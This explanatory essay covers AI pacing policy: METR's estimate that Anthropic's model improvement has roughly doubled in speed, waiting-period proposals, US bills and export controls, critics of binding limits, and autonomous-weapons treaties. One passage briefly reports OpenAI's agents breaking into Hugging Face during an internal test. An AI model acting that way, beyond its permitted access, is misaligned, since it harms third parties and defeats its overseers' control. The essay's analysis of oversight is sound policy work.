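AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. A model that does part of this work helps its developer sooner finish the next model, which can do a larger part. If AI systems could eventually design and train their successors without people, that would be full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this has not happened and is not inevitable. But it reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did, on average, from 2021 to 2025.

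Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because a team can write eight times as much code without learning eight times as much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has better evidence. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

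Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's pace is now 1.9 times its old level, and on a simple reading it would be only about 1.2 times that level without AI's help. METR is more confident that growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

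Outsiders cannot fully check any of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said, plausibly, that it was protecting information that could speed up its competitors. But the redactions show the limits of evaluators who work on a company's terms, since METR could tell the public that Anthropic had removed evidence but not what it was. A law could give a regulator the right to see all of it.

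METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an internal threshold meant to give early warning of AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold. Four months is a long time if progress has doubled in speed, and this may be the best argument for letting someone other than the developer decide when a threshold applies.

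### What a waiting period would do

A waiting period would delay when a new model starts to speed up research, but the company could continue its research with the best model that had already finished its wait.

Suppose each new model takes 240 days of unaided human research. The company's present model doubles the speed of research, and the next three will make it three, four and six times as fast. Without a wait, the company starts using each model the day it is ready. With a 60-day wait, it keeps using the previous model for 60 days before switching.

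| | Days to build, no wait | Days to build, 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First new model | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 80 | 100 |
| Third | 60 | 75 |
| Fourth | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 355 |

The second model takes the company 100 days. It does 120 days' worth of work in the first 60 days, at double speed, and the other 120 in 40 days, at triple speed. By the time it finishes the fourth model, it has gone through three waits totalling 180 days but lost only 55 days. The wait matters more as the cycle speeds up, adding a quarter to the time for the second model and half to the time for the fourth.

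A more detailed model gives a similar result. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a simulation of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The exact numbers depend on a speculative simulation, but the reason for them doesn't, since the older model is only slightly worse than the new one. If Amodei wants an extra year or two, the waiting period would supply only a fraction of it, and the rest would have to come from his fifth principle.

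A longer wait would slow progress more. The AI Futures Project has discussed letting only models trained at least nine months ago assist with AI research. In the example above, if the present model were already old enough, a nine-month rule would stretch the 300 days to about 450.

The law would also have to specify when the waiting period starts, since developers save many versions of a model during training. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash of each version, a short code that identifies its exact parameters. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. It could keep training the model in the meantime, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency, such as to stop another model that was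 already causing damage.

Anthropic has adopted a short version of the wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. This is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The company also delayed training its next generation of models from November to January. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). He calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop them, as it dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

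### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

A bill that would require outside testing is already before the US Senate. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill.

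The Department of Energy would run a testing programme to find out how likely these systems are to escape control, help an adversary build weapons or cause other serious harm. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include code, training data and the model's parameters. No one could deploy a covered system without meeting these requirements. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no maximum. The largest companies could probably afford the minimum, which would come to $365 million over a year.

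This is a hard legal limit, but it is narrower than it first appears. Developers must take part in the tests, but the bill doesn't set a standard their systems must meet. A company could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release the model, unless another law stopped it. The bill also counts a system as deployed only when the developer gives outsiders access to it, so a company could use an untested model for its own research. Amodei's outline fills both gaps but has yet to become a bill, while S. 2938 already is one and has sponsors from both parties. S. 2938 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

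### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, shares Amodei's worry about AI that improves itself. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, he warned that the world could be close to a tipping point where AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and using AI for people's benefit.

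The parts on disclosure and independent checks resemble Amodei's first three principles. None of the four headings sets a limit on the pace of AI development, though, and agreements among G20 leaders are normally political promises without legal penalties. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI bill, but *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), in Business Quarter, reported that Burnham wanted international principles first. The compact could therefore help spread common standards while giving ministers a reason to delay binding ones.

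### Powers Washington has already used

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models, without any new law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked only for voluntary access to advanced models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

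Export controls let the department require a licence before sensitive technology reaches foreigners, and deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison. A company that sells access to a model over the internet has customers in many countries, so an export rule can easily end up restricting the whole product. Although the framework in the June order is formally voluntary, a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate.

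Supporters of pacing see the episode as evidence that officials can stop a powerful model quickly, but also that legislation is needed. Congress wrote export controls to keep technology from foreign rivals, and a model can be dangerous without ever leaving the country. Companies also do not know what standard they have to meet. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration would not disclose how its testing framework worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A licensing law could set public criteria and give companies a right of appeal.

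### Slowing down and stopping

People who want a ban object that pacing only postpones the danger. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to only 84 days.

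The comparison to a driver is fair if the driver learns nothing on the way, but Amodei argues that developers do learn and that the risk depends on how carefully they build. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because it would delay great benefits and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and it has a great deal of money at stake.

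Amodei says that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that staying in the lead also pushes them to build faster. Mowshowitz believes the practices are still badly inadequate, and if so, the improvement is not worth the added speed.

The two camps are closest on the fifth principle. If companies had to prove to a regulator that a model's safety had kept up with its abilities, pacing would have the same effect as a ban until someone knew how to control a superintelligence. But if the regulator accepted a large volume of test results as proof, pacing would delay superintelligence by a few months. The standard of proof therefore matters more than the length of the waiting period, and Amodei has said much less about it.

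### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. Sacks thinks developers are responsible for making their own products safe, and he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that talk of pacing works as a moat that keeps competitors away from the leader.

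Critics who want regulation make the charge too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is necessary, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both object to who writes the rules, so stricter rules written by someone else would answer their complaint, though they would not satisfy Sacks.

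The details of the plan give some support to both sides. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually ask for a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws and protects companies that comply from lawsuits. Amodei instead wants federal law to be a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and says a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Small companies would also escape most of the burden, because the rules apply only near the frontier.

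However, a rule can help the leading company without protecting it from lawsuits. Anthropic already has embedded evaluators and has moved many of its technical staff to safety work, so it could meet the new requirements more easily than a company that was still catching up. The delay has not obviously hurt Anthropic either. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, though the rise may have had other causes. Anthropic's motives would matter less if Congress set the thresholds and an independent agency chose the evaluators.

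## The case against binding limits on AI development

Some opponents of a ban on superintelligence, including President Trump and his adviser David Sacks, reject almost any general law that would slow AI development. Others would accept compulsory testing or licensing but think a ban goes too far. Both groups argue that limits would deprive people of the benefits of better AI, help China, address the wrong danger or concentrate power. The arguments about benefits and China are stronger against a long ban than against a 60-day wait. The argument about power is strongest against licensing, because a licensing agency decides who may continue developing AI.

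### Lost benefits

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, responded to the Sanders–Casar bill the day its sponsors announced it, calling a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs. He regards the benefits as already tangible and many of the worst risks as speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue while developers keep building stronger models.

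A biologist could once spend years working out the shape of a single protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million, and researchers use the predictions to look for new drugs. If stronger AI would bring more advances like this, limits that delay it will also delay cures, and some people will die waiting for them. Nobody can name these people in advance, but that is also true of the victims of a future AI catastrophe.

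AlphaFold is weak evidence against the bill, though, because it took far fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which the proposed pause begins. Scientists could still build specialised systems of AlphaFold's size, but they would lose access to new general-purpose models, which might help researchers in every field.

The length of the delay matters a great deal. If stronger AI would save a million lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to 2 million deaths, or 0.025% of the world's 8 billion people, so it would be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. A century-long ban would lead to 100 million deaths and would have to cut the risk by more than 1.25 points. Castro's argument is fifty times stronger against the century-long ban than against the two-year delay, but neither calculation helps much without an estimate of the risk.

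Supporters of limits reply that the risk is no longer purely speculative. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, described a UN scientific report warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, wrote that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. The employees' view is evidence that developers have trouble controlling what they build, but it doesn't show how likely extinction is.

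Better forecasts would narrow the disagreement but not end it, because the two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Castro objects to giving up benefits on the basis of predictions about what AI might become. In a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The bill's sponsors think developers should have to show that they can control a system before they build it.

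### National advantage and the administration's position

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and he compared people who warn about AI to people who warned about global warming. He refused to "stifle growth" of a technology he expected to outdo the industrial revolution, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Earlier that month he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

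Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had raised the same objection to international control a year earlier, when he told the Security Council that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

After Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performed strongly in July 2026, Sacks argued that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet". He wanted the country to win at AI in the same way "while addressing risks in a targeted way", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A company that needs no permission can release a model as soon as it is ready. If only American companies have to wait for approval, Chinese companies can use the time to catch up. Castro adds that China will not stop just because the United States does, so an American ban would not remove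 the underlying risks. The United States would bear the ban's drawbacks and still face a superintelligence built elsewhere.

House Speaker Mike Johnson also cited China when he opposed a moratorium in September, and said the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Sacks told Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down, since the leading labs were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. One company can slow down on its own without permission, but competitors who agree to do so together can break antitrust law. Saunders notes that the labs had asked Congress for an antitrust bill. On 29 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

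The administration's position makes binding limits hard to pass even if Congress wants them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the newly elected Congress to be more inclined to regulate. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that a bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which Congress can override only with two-thirds majorities in both houses. He sees a chance for a light-touch law that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation.

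Trump objects to international oversight and to new general rules, but he has been willing to use his existing powers to restrict a particular company. In the post about the "hoax", he also claimed vast criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies and mentioned Amodei by name. Roytburg reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration stalled the release of its Mythos model.

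Many supporters of limits accept that American limits alone are not enough. Sanders urged Trump to work with President Xi Jinping on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", according to Roll Call.

Trump has also weakened the case against a short delay. He told the UN that the United States was leading China "by a lot", and if that is true, it could wait two or three months without losing its lead. Sacks's warning about Kimi K3 makes more sense if the lead is small. Researchers can partly measure the lead by comparing models, but they can only forecast what China would do if the United States slowed down.

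Supporters of a ban also reply that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and everyone else suffers too. But this reply doesn't cover the weaker systems that the Sanders–Casar bill would pause. The national-advantage argument is harder to answer for those systems because they could bring large military and economic advantages while remaining under human control.

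### Limiting AI or preparing for it

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that both the industry and its fiercest critics misunderstand the problem. They expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change much more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. In their view, many AI executives imagine a superintelligence that removes every obstacle, and some of the strongest critics share that picture. Those critics therefore concentrate on slowing AI's progress and pay too little attention to other ways of keeping society safe.

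In one of their examples, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find better ways to test drugs. The time and capacity needed for trials also affect Castro's argument about lost benefits. If trials are merely slow, a drug found a year later reaches patients a year later. But if hospitals can run only a limited number of trials, extra drugs will have to wait their turn, and a one-year pause in AI development may harm patients very little.

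Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basic view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They object to treating AI as if it were a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are blunter in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They trace today's arguments about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that this "dream" still shapes debate.

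Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. A hospital that fixes software flaws quickly and keeps offline copies of its records is safer from an AI-assisted attack, whoever built the AI. A limit on American laboratories would not protect the hospital from a foreign model or one that criminals had copied. The researchers expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that keeping AI out of the wrong hands can be the main defence.

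They also question how soon AI could take over AI research. Most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on these. It has done much worse on open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before covers well-specified tasks, so it does not contradict this. If people are still needed to choose good questions and judge unclear results, research may speed up for a while and then be limited by how fast people can do that work. Amodei's proposed speed limit would then be less urgent.

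But AI may quickly harm even organisations that are slow to adopt it. A hospital can spend three years deciding whether to buy a system, while an attacker can use AI against it without waiting for that decision. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had adopted them. Resilience also works best against harms that people can recover and learn from, and supporters of a ban fear a disaster that would leave no chance to do so.

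The two approaches are partly compatible. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change "can buy valuable time", though they warn against preserving the status quo for its own sake. For example, a hospital could use an extra year to fix its software. Their argument is therefore much stronger against a ban as the main defence than against modest pacing. The disagreement is mostly about forecasts, and researchers can test part of it soon. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended evaluations as models improve. If agents start producing research that experts accept, the case for a speed limit will strengthen.

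### Concentration of power

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on a plausible economic argument, whatever Anthropic's motives are. VandeHei and Allen quoted him as saying that risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thinks such rules would not work at all for the many small, customised models that businesses use. In March he had objected to what he called "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", according to the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2026).

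How much this matters depends on the compute threshold. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ associated with leading models. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, and that complying with the law costs $10 million per model.

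| Size of training run (operations) | Computing cost | Compliance cost as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | about 70% |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | about 7% |
| 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | about 0.7% |

These figures are rough, and a sensible law would require less of smaller developers. But the figures show why a threshold of 10²⁵ could keep a start-up out of the market, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's threshold of 10²⁶ would mostly affect companies that can afford to comply.

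Amodei says that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help smaller competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, reported that many of the laws Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. His co-founder Jack Clark told critics that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that both men's concern about safety was genuine. Even if it is, a company can profit from a rule it sincerely supports.

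Exemptions help less with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that these models can set the price without winning much of the market. If a leading company charges too much, its customers have a reason to switch. In October, Meta released an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two desktop computers.

A regulator could not recall an open model after thousands of people had downloaded it. An agency that must be able to reverse a release would therefore have to refuse to permit the release of the most capable open models. That would remove a check on the large companies, although Amodei notes that open models only partly spread economic power, since training and running them still takes computing power.

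Safety advocates answer that people can customise downloadable models in ways that leave few safeguards. This freedom protects customers from a monopoly, but it also helps someone who wants to misuse the model. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about how much danger to accept for the sake of market competition.

Banning superintelligence would create no licences for large companies to win, since nobody would be allowed to build it. But under the proposed pause on advanced AI, companies that already had models above the threshold could keep selling them, while newcomers could not train models to compete. The longer it took to set up the new department, the longer the existing companies would keep that advantage.

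Licensing also lets a government punish a company it dislikes by refusing it a licence, and Trump's remarks about Amodei make this worry easy to understand. But the US government acted against Anthropic without a licensing law, and a statute with public criteria might leave officials less freedom to do this than they have now.

Leaving companies alone can also concentrate power. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point out that the United States never properly regulated the markets AI depends on, including cloud computing, search and app stores, and that this led to greater concentration and secrecy. They want Congress to create a new expert agency so that officials no longer have to stretch laws written for other industries. This history weakens the claim that unregulated markets stay open, but it doesn't show that a new agency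 would resist pressure from the companies it supervised.

### Critics who want enforceable rules without a ban

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted something more measured than the Sanders–Casar bill, but he has asked for more than voluntary promises. Roll Call reported that three weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, he wrote an article urging Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal that would "end the reckless competition". Such a deal would bind both countries, and it would be a hard limit if it had penalties.

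On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed another kind of limit. VandeHei and Allen report that it would set shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it were perfectly aligned, meaning that it had the goals its makers intended. They share much of the worry behind a ban, but would let companies continue as long as they could prove each step safe.

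Supporters of a ban can reply that an international agreement may take years to negotiate, and that companies will keep building AI in the meantime. An American law might also give negotiators something to offer. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures in September, but neither the United States nor China backed the call.

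## The case for prohibiting or restricting AI in lethal targeting

The campaign against autonomous weapons first asked for a total ban. Today Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC want to ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), 130 countries support a binding treaty. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC repeated their call for one in August. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that they said even arms manufacturers wanted clearer law.

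### The two tiers

The most detailed proposal is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC counts a weapon as autonomous if, after a person switches it on, its sensors trigger an attack when something matches a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radio signal of a type of military vehicle. The weapon does not have to use AI. Landmines count, as do the automatic guns that warships use against incoming missiles, so banning everything that fits this definition would remove defences that few people object to.

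The treaty would prohibit:

- autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- autonomous weapons that someone designs or uses to target people directly

It would restrict all other autonomous weapons by:

- target type, allowing only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars
- place and duration, limiting the area where the weapon operates and how long it stays active
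- scale, including the number of attacks it can make
- situation, allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- human supervision, so that, as far as feasible, a person can watch the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off

If such supervision is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself. The ICRC gives no figures for hours, square kilometres or number of strikes, so negotiators would have to set them or leave them to commanders.

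Limiting targets to objects that are military "by nature" excludes many lawful targets. A hotel is a military target while troops sleep in it, and so is a pickup truck while it carries soldiers to the front, but both can become civilian again within hours. A weapon that identifies trucks by their shape may target one carrying a fleeing family.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) divides weapons slightly differently from the ICRC. Its proposed treaty starts with a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, then bans autonomous weapons that work without such control or that target people, and regulates the others. If an army fully understood how a drone worked but left it to hunt tanks across a whole province for a week, the ICRC would deal with this through its limits on area and duration, whereas Human Rights Watch would probably treat the drone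 as a banned weapon. Human Rights Watch would also apply the treaty to police forces, partly because it fears that governments could use such weapons against protesters.

### The same drone in both tiers

Armies already have drones, such as Israel's Harpy, that circle over an area, detect the pulses of one type of air-defence radar and dive at the source.

The commander would first have to understand what triggers the drone, how often it makes mistakes and how it reacts to jamming. If its software kept changing the target profile in flight, the drone would probably be too unpredictable to be legal. If the profile were fixed and engineers had tested it thoroughly, the treaty would allow the drone under restrictions, because it targets equipment, not people, and a military radar is military by nature. The commander might limit it to 100 square kilometres, one hour and one strike, check that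 there are no civilians in the area, and keep a radio link for calling off the attack. If the link failed, the drone would have to disarm itself.

The limits on area and time work together. Suppose the commander has wrongly concluded that the area is clear, and one civilian ship an hour with a similar radar enters each 100 square kilometres. A drone searching 400 square kilometres for five hours would have 20 chances to pick the wrong target, compared with one under the tighter limits.

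Now the army adds a camera and sets the same drone to attack anyone carrying a rifle. The treaty would ban this use because the drone would be selecting people as targets. A smaller search area, a shorter flight or a supervisor with a stop button would not make it legal.

The radar's crew might also die in the first attack. The treaty would allow this if the attack was otherwise lawful, since the ban depends on what the weapon is aimed at, not on who dies. The ICRC points to a similar distinction in the law on mines, where most states have banned mines that a person sets off but not mines meant for vehicles. The distinction is practical because a radar remains a military object while a soldier can surrender at any moment, but it gives less protection to soldiers who work inside or beside a target.

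### Legal judgement

The law forbids attacking soldiers who surrender or who are too badly wounded to defend themselves. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed way to surrender, and that some states treat a white flag as surrender while others treat it only as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one preparing to fire it. A swarm of drones that could not tell the difference might keep attacking until there were no survivors, and the law also forbids fighting on that basis.

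Judging civilians can be just as hard. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base to help the enemy loses protection from attack while taking part in hostilities, but one who steals them to sell for personal gain does not, and the two thefts might look identical on video.

Human soldiers also get these judgements wrong, so the argument holds only if machines do worse. Human Rights Watch finds it implausible that autonomous weapons could ever make them well enough. That is a risky prediction, because AI has learned many tasks that once seemed to need human judgement. A small drone may lag well behind the best AI in a data centre, since it has a poor view, limited computing power and an enemy trying to deceive it. But this part of the argument would fail if drones eventually recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do.

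Better engineering could also weaken the argument about discrimination. Human Rights Watch cites tests of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from their faces. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of light-skinned men, but more than 20% of darker-skinned women in one case and more than 34% in the other two. Developers can measure and reduce such errors. It is harder to correct a system that mistakes male civilians for fighters because it has learned from military records that fighters are usually men.

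The ICRC also argues that users of an autonomous weapon must judge before launch whether its attacks will be lawful, even though the military advantage they weigh against civilian harm can change quickly. Destroying a radar may be very valuable an hour before an air raid and nearly worthless once the raid is over. A drone that recognises radars perfectly may still have no information about the raid.

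Better technology would answer only part of the case for restrictions. The ICRC asks users to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", and a commander might meet that standard with a very reliable drone without knowing its exact target. But someone would still have to decide how much civilian harm a target justified, and the ICRC insists that a person make that decision. The ICRC wants a treaty partly because states disagree about what limits follow from existing law.

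The ICRC also rejects the claim that new weapons will be more precise, pointing to the widespread devastation in today's most technologically advanced wars. That devastation is weak evidence against autonomous weapons in particular, because ordinary bombs and shells caused much of it, but it does show that precise weapons do not protect civilians if commanders use them carelessly or on a huge scale.

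### Responsibility for unlawful deaths

Suppose a drone that hunts people mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle and kills him. To convict someone of a crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that the person intended the wrong or knowingly took an unjustified risk. Human Rights Watch argues that it would be hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable act of a machine they could not understand. Suing the programmers would also run into legal obstacles, it argues, so the farmer's family could be left without a remedy.

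The ICRC emphasises that a person always decides to launch the weapon and remains accountable for that decision. On this view, a commander who launches a drone without understanding what it might hit has already broken the law, much as if they had fired blindly. The claim that no one could be responsible is therefore too strong in principle, though prosecutors might still struggle to prove what the commander knew.

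Responsibility is harder to assign when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon that makes a freak error. There may be nobody to convict, but the same is true when a guided bomb malfunctions. Better technology would make fatal errors rarer, but it wouldn't make anyone guilty of those that still happened. Lawmakers could require the state to compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault. The argument about responsibility therefore supports new liability rules at least as well as it supports a ban.

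### Human dignity

Christof Heyns, the UN expert who called for national moratoria in 2013, objected that people would become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons", as quoted by Human Rights Watch (2024). In this view, how a decision to kill is made matters as well as the result. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth or feel compassion, and its developers have reduced its future victims to data long before any attack. Human Rights Watch says the objection would stand even if the weapons never made an error.

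The same objection seems to apply to much of ordinary warfare. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates may know nothing about the people there. Supporters can reply that someone in the crew could still hesitate or refuse. Human Rights Watch cites research suggesting that most soldiers strongly resist killing, but it also accepts that machines would not kill out of fear or anger.

The argument is hardest to defend if autonomous weapons would save lives. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and drones would kill five, someone who thinks machines must never decide to kill people would have to accept the five extra deaths. Further tests of the drones could not settle that person's disagreement with someone who would choose the drones because they would kill fewer people.

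The dignity argument supports the ban on targeting people much more strongly than the limits on radar-hunting drones. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line nobody should cross, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Geneva talks have focused on compliance with the law of armed conflict, and Stop Killer Robots complained in August 2026 that states had still not addressed weapons that target people.

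### Spread and escalation

Like the signatories of the 2015 letter, the ICRC expects autonomous weapons to spread to armed groups and criminals. Better technology would make this worse, because a cheap, reliable drone that finds its own victims is useful to gangs as well as armies. Such a drone would also help attackers who lack enough trained pilots.

Faster weapons could also make wars harder to contain. If two countries' autonomous weapons fired in response to each other, a mistaken strike could grow into a battle before either government understood what had happened. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that many participants at a UN meeting in June 2026 had a similar worry about military AI in general. They feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and raise the risk of unintended escalation.

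It is less clear how much a treaty could do about either danger. Criminals would not obey it, though it could shrink the stockpiles they buy or steal from. The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent. States agreed to restrict them in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, and most banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997. The number of victims has since fallen greatly, even though some military powers will not give up their mines before their rivals do. But targeting software, unlike mines, can be copied at almost no cost and run on an ordinary drone.

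The ICRC considers early bans, like the one on blinding lasers, the most successful. It says armies still typically use autonomous weapons against objects, so a ban on targeting people could still come early enough. That opportunity may not last, because Stop Killer Robots reports that autonomous weapons are now reaching the battlefield in Ukraine.

### Software that recommends targets

An army could avoid the treaty's ban on drones that hunt people by adding an approval button. If the drone sends a picture to an operator, who must press the button before it attacks, the drone no longer selects and attacks a target without human intervention. The ban would not apply even if the operator had only three seconds to decide and approved every picture.

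Software at headquarters that gives an officer a list of suggested targets falls outside most treaty proposals for the same reason. The ICRC expressly excludes it from its paper on autonomous weapons and refers readers to a separate submission on military AI. Human Rights Watch says that decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons, but its proposed duty to keep human control over "the use of force" applies to conduct rather than a type of weapon, so it might cover some of this software.

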